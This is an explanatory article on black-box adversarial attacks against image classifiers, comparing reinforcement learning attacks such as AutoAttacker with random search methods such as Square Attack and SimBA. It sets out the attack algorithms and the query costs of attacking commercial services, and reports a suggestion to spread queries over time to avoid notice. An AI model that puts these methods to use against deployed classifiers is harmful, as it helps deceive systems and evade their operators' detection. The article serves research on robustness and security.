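# Reinforcement learning as a search method for adversarial images, and why early attacks had low success rates

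## Fooling a classifier without gradients, stated as a reinforcement learning problem

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. People usually don't notice the change. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can use calculus to compute the alteration. An outsider who can only submit pictures and see the classifier's answers has to search for one, and each submission takes time and often costs money. One way to search is reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. An early attack of this kind, from 2019, succeeded on as few as 6% of images, but some later ones match or beat the best methods that propose changes at random.

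### Classifiers, adversarial images and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Inception-v3, a network trained on the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. The classifier computes a score for each class, usually a probability, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

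An attacker adds an alteration, or perturbation, δ to an original image x whose correct label is y. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) counts x + δ as adversarial when the classifier's label differs from y, the size of δ is at most ε, and every number in x + δ lies between 0 and 1. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets every number in the image move by up to 0.05 at once, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so it limits the total change. *Square Attack* uses an L2 budget of 5 on ImageNet. Moving all 268,203 numbers by 0.05 would produce an L2 length of about 26, roughly five times that budget, so an attacker under an L2 budget has to choose which numbers to change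 most.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one class that the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, give the two standard objectives, here in their untargeted form. The first looks for the largest loss within a budget:

maximise L(Z(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

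The second looks for the smallest change that flips the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to arg max Z(x + δ) ≠ y

Z(x) lists the classifier's scores for image x, L is a loss that grows as the classifier gets worse at recognising y, and p names the norm. Some attacks of the second type start with a perturbation large enough to fool the classifier and then shrink it. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) point out that such attacks always succeed 100% of the time, so a success rate is informative only alongside a budget. For attackers without access to the weights, they also add a second constraint, a cap B on the number of queries, where each query submits one image to the classifier.

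### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise as each number in the image increases. A few steps along the gradient are often enough to fool the classifier, with the image clipped back into the budget after each step. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, which are class probabilities under score-based access and just the predicted class under hard-label access.

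Attacks need many more queries when the classifier returns less information. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05. When the classifier returned all its probabilities, the attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When it returned only its top class and that class's probability, they succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. When it returned only the top label, they succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, then charged about $2.40 per thousand predictions. At that price, the median attack would cost roughly $28 per image with all the probabilities and $6,500 with only the top label.

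### Searching without gradients

Any reinforcement learning attack has to justify itself against simpler methods. The most literal of them rebuilds the gradient by finite differences. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raised one number in the image by a tiny amount h, lowered it by the same amount, and divided the difference in the loss f by 2h:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Estimating one entry of the gradient takes two queries, so estimating the full gradient once for Inception-v3 takes 536,406. Chen and colleagues avoided this by estimating 128 randomly chosen entries at a time and updating only those. For large images, they searched for a coarse perturbation and then enlarged it. They also used logarithms of the probabilities in the loss, because a well-trained network often places nearly all its probability on one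 class, and without the logarithm early progress would barely change the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues replaced single pixels with random noise. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n noise images uᵢ, queries the classifier at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, and averages the noise images, each weighted by the difference it made to the probability p of the chosen class:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [p(x + σuᵢ) − p(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

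The attack then takes a step using only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate and clips the result to stay within the budget. Ilyas and colleagues report that the estimator uses two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel estimation. It has the same form as the basic policy gradient in reinforcement learning.

NES estimates each gradient from scratch. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that this is close to the best anyone can do without prior knowledge of the gradient, but observed that attackers have such knowledge. Successive gradients along an attack point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is about 0.9, where 1 means identical), and neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. Their Bandits attack therefore carries a running estimate from one step to the next and stores it at a coarser resolution than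 the image. Each round uses two queries, one with a random vector added to the estimate and one with it subtracted, and shifts the estimate towards whichever version raised the loss more. Against Inception-v3, under an L∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, Bandits failed in 4.6% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for NES, and used an average of 1,117 queries, compared with 1,735.

SimBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, does not estimate a gradient. It picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, either single pixel values or cosine waves across the image, and adds a small step in that direction. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular and SimBA never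 repeats one, T steps of length s produce a perturbation with an L2 length of at most s√T, so 400 steps of 0.2 reach at most 4. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the cosine version succeeded on 97.8% of images with 1,283 queries on average. That test allowed up to 10,000 steps, enough for an L2 length of 20. When Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the same version to an L2 length of 5 and 10,000 queries, it failed on 12.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 35.5% for Inception-v3. They attribute part of its inefficiency to the perpendicular directions, because a later step cannot undo a poor earlier one.

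Square Attack, their own method, is the standard example of random search. In its L∞ form it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule. For a 299-pixel-wide image and 10,000 queries it shrinks from 67 pixels to 4.
3. Place the square at a random position, draw one random sign per colour channel, add +2ε or −2ε throughout the square, and clip the result back into the budget. Nearly every number in the square now sits exactly ε above or below its original value.
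4. Query the classifier. If the loss that the attack minimises (the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others) has fallen below its previous best, keep the square. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

Much of Square Attack's efficiency comes from its design details. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels with independent signs instead of squares, the average number of queries needed to fool ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They attribute the advantage of squares to the first layer of convolutional networks, which scans the image with small square filters, so a compact patch of one colour can change a filter's output more than the same number of scattered pixels. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none of the 1,000 test images for ResNet-50.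 Against a third network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies both SimBA and Square Attack as random search methods.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes choices and an environment responds to them. The agent picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and finds that the environment has moved from its current state to a new one. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that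 the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is a run from a starting state to a stopping point.

The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of an episode's rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts about 39% as much as the same reward on the first. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

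The agent chooses actions using its policy, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions. This distribution is close to arbitrary at first. Training makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts the reward or return of an action. If the critic is accurate, the policy can improve using its predictions, without trying each action in the environment.

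Algorithms also differ in what experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions the current policy has just taken, and discards them after the update because they no longer reflect how the agent behaves. An off-policy algorithm keeps old actions and rewards in a replay buffer and can learn from them repeatedly. This lets an attacker reuse the results of earlier queries instead of making a new query for every update.

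### The attack as a decision process

Domico and colleagues state the attack as a reinforcement learning problem. The state consists of the current altered image, its correct label and the classifier's outputs for it. An action is a choice of five numbers in the image and a change of at most 0.05 to each. In the version that maximises loss within a budget, the environment applies the changes, clips the result to fit the budget and queries the classifier once. If the probability of the correct class has fallen, the environment keeps the altered image; otherwise the image stays as it was. The reward is the drop in the logarithm of that probability, and the episode ends when the classifier mislabels the image or the agent reaches a maximum number of steps.

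In an example with invented numbers, the classifier's first query on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat returns "cat" with probability 0.90. The first action darkens five values near the ear and lowers that probability to 0.72, for a reward of log(0.90/0.72) = 0.22. The second action would raise it to 0.80, so the environment rejects the change and the reward is 0. The third lowers it from 0.72 to 0.45, for a reward of 0.47. The fourth lowers it to 0.30, for a reward of 0.41, and raises the probability of "dog" to 0.55. The label is now wrong, so the episode ends after five queries.

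The four rewards add up to 1.10, which is log(0.90/0.30), because the intermediate values cancel. Without discounting, a slow attack therefore gets the same return as a quick one that ends at the same probability. Discounting gives the agent a reason to use fewer queries. With γ = 0.9, the episode returns 0.90, but it would have returned 0.97 without the wasted second action.

The acceptance rule is the same as Square Attack's. If the policy picked its five values at random, the procedure would be a rather weak form of random search, since changing five scattered values alters the image much less than changing a square. Reinforcement learning can improve on this only by proposing better changes, and the agent can learn to do that only by querying the classifier.

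### Per-image search and trained policies

Researchers have used the agent in two ways. The first is per-image search, in which the agent starts untrained on every image, learns only from its queries on that image, and stops at the first success. Krone and colleagues use this approach. Queries used for learning count towards the total for that image, so the results can be compared directly with those of SimBA or Square Attack under the same limits.

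The alternative is to train a policy before attacking. Domico and colleagues trained one agent on half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then fixed its policy and attacked the other half. They argue that treating each image as a separate problem understates what reinforcement learning can do, because the agent never gets to apply what it learned from one image to another. Krone and colleagues object that a dedicated training phase departs from the usual aim of black-box attacks, which is to perturb each image independently with as few queries as possible.

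The disagreement is largely about whether to count the queries used in training. If training takes a million queries and the attacker then uses the policy on 10,000 images, it adds 100 queries per image, more than the 73 that Square Attack needed on average for ResNet-50. Over a million images, it adds one query per image. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long period to avoid notice, or train on a substitute model, which would eliminate most of the training queries to the target.

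This kind of reuse was a large part of the original appeal. In *AutoAttacker* (2019), Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen objected that existing methods discard what they have learned when they move to the next image. They gave two further reasons for using reinforcement learning. It doesn't assume that the target is differentiable, so it can still work when the target, such as a malware detector, outputs only yes or no. It also copes with delayed rewards, which suits a search where several exploratory changes may have to combine before the label flips.

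Those two reasons also apply largely to SimBA and Square Attack, which explore and do not need a differentiable target. However, they draw their proposals from distributions that a person fixed beforehand, while an agent can shift its proposals towards whatever has worked. Reuse across images is a more distinctive advantage, because only a trained policy has it. An agent that starts afresh on each image lacks that advantage and also starts out behind Square Attack, which has stripes, squares and extreme values built into its design. An untrained agent has to use queries to find substitutes for that knowledge, unless its designers build some of it in.

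## An early attack and its low success rate: AutoAttacker, 2019

AutoAttacker was an early attempt to reuse what an attack learns on one image when attacking the next. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues presented it in June 2019 at a workshop of the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in Stockholm. They tested it on a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded on 6% of images when it had to make the network predict one particular wrong digit and could change each pixel by at most 0.3.

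### How the agent worked

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The agent's state was a list of 300 numbers: ten marked the target digit, ten were the classifier's output probabilities, and 280 were extracted from the image by a convolution. Its action was a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, which the attack added to the image. A single step could therefore change every pixel, whereas Domico and colleagues' agent changes five values at a time.

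Pixel changes can take any value within a range, so an agent cannot compare every possible action. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in a given state. The critic predicts the return from taking action a in state s, and this prediction is written Q(s, a). Each network had two hidden layers of 512 units and roughly 820,000 adjustable weights.

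Each step of the attack went as follows:

1. The actor proposed 784 changes, and the attack added random noise to them so that the agent would also try changes its policy did not yet favour.
2. The attack altered the image, queried the classifier and calculated a reward from the target digit's score, its lead over the other digits and the size of the change.
3. It stored the old state, the action, the reward and the new state in a replay buffer.
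4. It drew a random batch of stored steps from the buffer and updated each network once.

The random draw matters because consecutive queries on one image are very similar, and training on them in order would bias the networks. For each stored step in the batch, the critic's prediction moves towards a better-informed value:

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and μ′(s′) is the action the actor would choose there. The discount factor γ was 0.9. Q′ and μ′ are copies of the critic and actor networks that change more slowly. After each update, they move a tenth of the way towards the current networks. Without these copies, every update to the critic would also shift the value it is trained to match.

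The actor learns from the critic's slope. Its weights θ move in the direction

∇J ≈ average over the batch of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s)

The first factor is how much the predicted return would change if each of the 784 numbers rose slightly, and the second is how the actor's weights affect those numbers. The critic's gradient thus replaces the classifier's. If it is accurate, the actor moves towards more damaging changes, but a flat or wrong critic gives the actor no useful direction.

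An episode covered one test image and ended at the first success or after 100 steps. The agent then moved to the next image, keeping its networks and buffer. In targeted attacks, the target was always the next digit up, so a 1 had to be classified as a 2. This made runs easy to compare and reproduce, but it covered only 10 of the 90 possible pairs of original and target digits. It also made the task easier for an agent that learns across images, since there were only ten conversions to learn.

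### The results

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues listed their targeted results beside figures for three other attacks. C&W, by Carlini and Wagner, is a white-box attack. ZOO, by Chen and colleagues, uses finite differences. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered images, combines the most successful ones and adds random mutations.

| Attack | Goal | L∞ | Success rate | Mean queries |
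|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W (white-box) | Targeted | 0.3 | 100% | – |
| ZOO | Targeted | 0.3 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| GenAttack | Targeted | 0.3 | 100% | 996 |
| AutoAttacker | Targeted | 0.3 | 6% | 19 |
| AutoAttacker | Targeted | 0.4 | 44% | 11 |
| AutoAttacker | Untargeted | 0.4 | 73.4% | 55 |

AutoAttacker describes its results as preliminary and a proof of concept, and its comparison as indirect. Its impressively low query counts cover only successful episodes. Each failed episode used all 100 steps, so the number of queries per success was far higher when failures are included.

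Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 multiplied the targeted success rate by seven. Both budgets are large. A budget of 0.4 equals 102 of the usual 255 brightness steps, and Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any MNIST image solid grey. AutoAttacker's better results therefore come from a budget close to one that can erase the digit.

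The 100-step limit accounts for part of the gap with the other attacks. GenAttack used about ten times as many queries on average, and ZOO used some 20,000 times as many. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledged the trade-off and suggested that running new episodes on the failed images would raise the success rate. Targeted attacks on MNIST are also hard to complete in a single step. Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the full gradient by finite differences, using 1,568 queries per image, and took one step along it. This made the network classify the image as a randomly chosen target digit about 30% of the time on three of four networks and 61% on the fourth. Repeating such steps raised the rate to nearly 100% but took 62,720 queries.

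Attacks can still succeed with a query limit of this order, at least when any wrong digit counts as success. With about 200 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.3, Bhagoji and colleagues achieved an untargeted success rate of 61.5% on one network by estimating the gradient for random groups of eight pixels. They reached 88.1% by estimating it along the 100 directions in which digit images vary most, which requires a set of representative images. AutoAttacker's untargeted rate of 73.4% falls between these two, with half as many queries allowed per image but a larger perturbation budget.

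### Why the agent stalled

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suspected that the two networks overfitted early and then kept each other from improving. If the exploration noise varies too little, the actions in the buffer resemble one another, and so do the classifier's responses to them. A critic trained only on near-identical examples would predict nearly the same return for every action. Its predictions would have almost no slope to guide the actor's updates, so the actor would keep producing much the same changes. Those changes would then fill the buffer, leaving the agent without the varied states and actions it needs to escape.

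They offered this as a possibility and published no measurements, such as the spread of the actions or of the critic's predictions, that would confirm it. Their noise formula does make it more plausible. In targeted attacks, the noise at step t of an episode was

H(t) = u · (x_T − x_O) / t

where u is random and uniform between 0 and 1, x_T is a randomly chosen real image of the target digit, and x_O is the original image. At the first step, the noise averages half the difference between the two images. By step 10 it has fallen to 5%, and by step 50 to 1%. For most of a long episode, then, the agent was exploring very little, which is the condition that would set off the stall. The noise was also narrow in direction, since it only ever pointed from one digit towards another.

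Too little training is a less likely explanation. If the agent went through the 10,000 test images once, it made about 950,000 queries in the targeted run at 0.3 and updated each network once per query. More updates on the same data would not have helped much if the data had stopped varying.

The number of dimensions may have mattered too. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues remarked that continuous-control tasks in the literature rarely had more than 20 action dimensions, while theirs had 784. They argued that their task was simpler in another respect, because it depended less on getting a long sequence of actions right. They thought this explained why the agent could succeed with relatively little data, and also why noise could overwhelm it before it found a way to the target.

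One image gives the critic too little data to fully determine its slope, which has 784 entries. Even if the return were a linear function of the action near the current image, the critic would need at least 784 independent actions, and an episode supplies at most 100. The rest of the information has to come from other images, where the slope may be different. NES and Bandits succeed with much rougher estimates of the slope, but they deliberately sample a new random direction each time. Actor-critic attacks can also succeed with high-dimensional actions. Krone and colleagues later used a related method with 3,072-number actions, and their untargeted attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image they tried.

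Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also found that training could be unstable. With a high discount factor and the reward term for the size of the change, the critic's predictions could grow out of control, and training would not converge. They thought an episode could also get stuck at a poor local maximum, and proposed resetting it whenever the reward rose too slowly.

### How much the noise could do alone

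The noise that may have explored too narrowly was also a fairly good attack on its own. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so where the original and target digits differ, they often differ by nearly 1. At such a pixel, the first noise added averages 0.5, which is more than either budget allows. An untrained actor could therefore start an episode by pushing much of the image to the budget's limit, toward a real example of the target digit.

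Bhagoji and colleagues tested a similar method that involves no learning and no queries. They took the average image of the original digit and the average image of the target digit, and moved every pixel by 0.3 in the direction of the difference. This hit the target on 5.84%, 15.0% and 35.5% of images for three networks with convolutional layers, and on 59.8% for a fourth without them. AutoAttacker used up to 100 queries per image and reached 6% at the same 0.3 budget, which is at the bottom of that range. The comparison shows that AutoAttacker's noise could plausibly have produced the whole 6%, but it doesn't prove that the learning was useless, because the two sets of results come from different networks and different choices of target.

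Running the attack with the noise but without the actor would show how much the noise contributed, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report no such run. The query counts offer only indirect evidence. Successful targeted attacks took 11 to 19 queries on average, early in the episode when the noise was still strong. Successful untargeted attacks took 55, although the task is easier, and their noise was uniform and not directed at a target. This difference would fit with the directed noise contributing much to the targeted successes. Selection could also explain it. The targeted attacks succeeded on only 6% or 44% of images, so their averages cover only the easiest ones, while the untargeted average covers 73.4% of images, including harder ones that take longer.

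The untargeted result is better evidence that the agent learned something, because its noise had no helpful direction. Bhagoji and colleagues found that adding random noise once, with a budget of 0.3, fooled the three convolutional networks on 4.1% to 8.5% of images. AutoAttacker's 73.4% is far higher, but it had a budget of 0.4 and up to 100 attempts per image. Repeated attempts would also have raised random noise's success rate, by an unknown amount.

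The success rates also appear to be averages over the whole run, including the early images, when the actor was untrained. An average of 6% could come from an agent that learned slowly, starting at zero and succeeding on 12% of images by the end, or from one that stayed at 6% throughout and learned nothing. A plot of success against the number of images attacked would distinguish the two cases, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did not publish one. They also did not compare the agent with one that started afresh on each image, so the experiments don't isolate the benefit of reusing what the agent learned on earlier images.

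### Other learned attackers of the period

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues described AutoAttacker as the first framework of its kind to use reinforcement learning. At least one earlier attack had used it on text. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) describes a policy network that rewrites sequences of words so that a text classifier performs a different task. The attacker sees only the classifier's labels, and the policy gets a reward when the label is the desired one and −1 when it is not. In the same years, image attacks that used reinforcement learning to place textured patches on a picture fooled ImageNet classifiers almost every time. These attacks made large changes to a small area instead of small changes everywhere.

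*Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) is the closest precedent for a network that learns to attack images. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to return a version that looks like the original but gets the wrong label. The training does not use reinforcement learning. Once trained, the autoencoder produces an adversarial image in a single pass. The attack reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% and a CIFAR-10 classifier's from 91.4% to 6.8%.

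The MNIST attack needed very large changes to do this. In Hayes and Danezis's comparison, their attacker succeeded on 99.3% of images with an average L∞ change of 2.39, while ZOO succeeded on every image with an average of 0.26. A change above 1 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so they must have used a different scale, but both averages come from the same table. Hayes and Danezis called their distances "marginally larger". When they put more weight on resemblance to the original, the average change fell to 1.23 and the success rate to 71.7%. AutoAttacker's success rate also fell as its changes got smaller, though far more sharply.

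It is also unclear how far the attack was black-box. Hayes and Danezis do not explain how they obtained the gradients for training the autoencoder. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, group it with attacks that estimate the gradient numerically from the classifier's predictions. A later version of the paper, retitled *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, leads with a white-box attack that backpropagates the target's error through its layers.

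The clearest case of outside access is Hayes and Danezis's test on a commercial service. They had Amazon's machine learning service train an MNIST model, then trained their attacker on the model's confidence scores, using 280,000 queries that cost $28. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 91.8% to 61.3%. Hayes and Danezis count this as 38.7% success, but that includes the 8.2% of images the model already got wrong. The same set-up succeeded on 73.2% of images against a local neural network, and they attribute the difference to Amazon's use of logistic regression, a simpler type of model. They report no stall like AutoAttacker's, in which an attacker stops varying its attempts and so stops learning.

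## A sequence of steps or a single decision

An attack can build up its perturbation over many steps, as AutoAttacker does, with each action altering the image left by the previous one. It can also propose a complete perturbation in one action, see the result and start again from the original image, as the attack of Krone and colleagues does. Both make many queries, but in the one-step form each query is a separate episode.

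### Dividing the credit among steps

When an agent takes a sequence of actions, it has to work out which of them produced the return. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the four rewards were 0.22, 0, 0.47 and 0.41, with a discount factor of 0.9. The environment rejected the second action, so it achieved nothing, but the discounted rewards from that step onwards still add up to 0.75. The fourth action flipped the label, but its return is only its own reward of 0.41. An agent that judged each action by the return that followed would therefore rate the second action above the fourth.

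Averaging over many episodes corrects such errors, but it takes queries. The basic policy gradient for an episode of T steps is

∇J = E[(∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)) · G]

Each term in the bracket is the change to the policy's weights that would make one action more likely, and the same return G multiplies all of them. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that when individual actions correlate weakly with the return, the variance of this estimate grows almost linearly with T. Keeping the noise constant then takes about T times as many episodes, each of which uses T queries. If the returns vary as much as before, going from one step to ten multiplies the queries per update by about 100.

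Discounting reduces the noise by shortening the effective horizon to about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. But it biases the estimate if the effects of actions last longer than that.

A critic can also help by estimating V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s. It can then score an action by r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better the action turned out than expected. The second action in the cat example left the state unchanged and earned no reward, so it scores 0.9V(s) − V(s) = −0.1V(s). This small penalty for a wasted query doesn't depend on what the agent did afterwards.

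### A critic that learns from its own estimates

This score relies on V(s′), which is itself an estimate. Training a critic towards a target that includes its own later prediction is called bootstrapping, and it can be unstable.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with a critic that has a single weight w. It values one state at w and the next at 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose the critic trains only on the first state, as it might when its data come from an older policy. The target is then 2γw, and each update changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. For any γ above 0.5, this pushes w away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 1 grows to about 2,200 in 100 updates.

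Training can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and a critic that generalises from one state to another, a combination called the "deadly triad". According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this happens because bootstrapping methods typically have no fixed objective to minimise.

Large networks are usually more stable than this example. van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of a Q-learning agent on 57 Atari games in which no true value could exceed 100. The simplest variant produced values above 100 in 94% of runs when the target contained one real reward before the estimate, and in 21% when it contained ten. The values never grew without limit and often came back down, but runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse. Slower-changing copies of the network, like AutoAttacker's, made the problem rarer, though AutoAttacker's critic could still diverge.

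Even a stable critic becomes less accurate over a long horizon. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that, without discounting, the critic's error at step t of a fixed path of H steps is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end:

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

Here eₜ is the gap between the critic's prediction at step t and the reward plus its next prediction. If these gaps are random and roughly independent, their total grows with √H, so over 100 steps it is typically ten times a single gap. If they all have the same sign, the total grows with H. The training loss measures only the single gaps, so it can be small even when the critic's prediction at the start of an episode is badly wrong.

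In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the horizon on an artificial combination lock. Each position has one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 positions, performance fell faster when targets used one real reward than when they used 64.

### The one-step form

If the agent proposes the whole perturbation at once, the episode ends after one query, so the return equals the reward r and the discount factor has no effect. The critic's target is r, which does not change as the critic is updated. Training the critic is therefore ordinary regression from perturbations to rewards. The critic can still fit poorly, but its errors no longer accumulate over steps, and there is no bootstrapping, which is one of the three elements of the deadly triad.

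Problems of this kind are called bandits, after slot machines. A gambler repeatedly chooses a machine, receives the payout immediately and has the same machines to choose from on the next turn. In an attack, each possible perturbation is a machine, and because perturbations vary continuously, the problem is a continuous bandit. The state never changes because every proposal starts from the same original image.

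Viquerat, Duvigneau and colleagues (2021), in *Policy-based optimization*, apply the same simplification to optimisation problems in general. They argue that one-step episodes are enough when the policy to be learned does not depend on the state, and they give their policy networks the same input every time. An attacker can also draw several proposals from the current policy and submit them together, since none depends on the result of another.

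The drawback of a single decision is that the action is much larger. The agent of Domico and colleagues chooses five values per step, while a one-step agent has to set all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and gets a single reward for them. It then has to divide the credit among pixel values instead of steps. Salimans and colleagues note that the number of optimisation steps can grow linearly with the number of dimensions, but add that the number of dimensions that matter may be far smaller than the number the agent controls.

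### The same calculation as NES

A simple one-step agent performs the same calculation as natural evolution strategies (NES), the method that estimates a gradient from random noise images. Suppose its policy draws the perturbation from a normal distribution:

δ = μ + σξ, with ξ ~ N(0, I)

Here μ is the average perturbation, which the agent adjusts, σ is a fixed spread and ξ is a noise image. The agent looks for the μ that maximises the expected reward J(μ) = E[R(δ)]. The function R covers everything that happens to a proposal: clipping it, querying the classifier and calculating the reward. With p(δ) as the probability density of δ, and all gradients taken with respect to μ,

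∇J = ∫ R(δ) ∇p(δ) dδ = ∫ R(δ) p(δ) ∇log p(δ) dδ = E[R(δ) ∇log p(δ)]

The second equality holds because ∇p = p ∇log p. The derivative never falls on R, so neither the classifier nor the clipping has to be differentiable. For a normal distribution, log p(δ) is −‖δ − μ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient is (δ − μ)/σ², which equals ξ/σ. Therefore

∇J = E[R·ξ] / σ

The agent can estimate this by trying each noise image with both signs, weighting it by the difference between the two rewards divided by 2σ, and averaging the results. This is the NES formula with the reward in place of the class probability, and Ilyas and colleagues derived their version the same way. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls the step that introduces the logarithm the log-likelihood trick, and Salimans and colleagues compare the resulting estimator to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. "Natural" refers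 to a rescaled gradient, but *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) notes that this coincides with the ordinary gradient when the variance is constant.

One pair of queries reveals little about which pixel values matter. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two rewards are 0.5 and 0.3. The weight is then (0.5 − 0.3)/(2 × 0.1) = 1, so the estimated gradient is the noise image itself. A pixel value whose noise was 1.2 gets a slope of 1.2, and one whose noise was −0.4 gets a slope of −0.4, whether or not either affected the classifier. Only averaging over many pairs can separate the pixel values that affect the classifier from the rest.

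### What reinforcement learning adds

An agent with this policy and the basic policy gradient should therefore perform about as well as NES, and it needs something beyond the formula to do better.

A critic might help because it lets the agent follow the slope of a fitted reward function instead of averaging noise images. However, if a linear critic is fitted by least squares to draws from the policy, its slope approaches E[R·ξ]/σ, the NES gradient, as the number of draws grows. To improve on NES, a critic has to capture something a linear function misses, such as pixels whose effects depend on one another, or learn from draws that NES would have discarded.

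Reusing old draws is awkward without a critic because the formula holds only for draws from the current policy. Viquerat and colleagues tried the standard correction, which weights each old draw by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Updates became unstable near the end of the search, so the researchers gave older rewards less weight instead. A one-step critic doesn't need the correction, since a perturbation earns the same reward whichever policy proposed it.

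The agent can also learn how to explore, by adjusting σ as well as μ, but this is not unique to reinforcement learning. CMA-ES, a well-established evolution strategy, adapts both the spread and the correlations of its proposals and carries information over from earlier rounds.

A bigger change is to make the proposal depend on the image. The fixed μ becomes μ(x), the output of a network, and its weights follow the gradient

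∇J = E[R·ξ·∇μ(x)] / σ

averaged over images as well as noise. This is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees some information before it chooses. A trained network can make a good first proposal for an image it has never seen, while NES begins each image with no idea of which direction to take. An agent that learns from scratch on each image has only its critic, its stored experience and its exploration to set it apart from NES.

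### Keeping only the improvements

The method of Domico and colleagues falls between a sequence of steps and a single decision. It keeps a proposed change only if the change lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class, so the sequence becomes a hill climb in which the agent learns which changes to try next.

Better proposals reduce the number of queries needed. If one random proposal in ten lowers the confidence and an image needs 20 improvements, the search takes about 200 queries. If the agent learns to make proposals that succeed one time in five, the search takes about 100.

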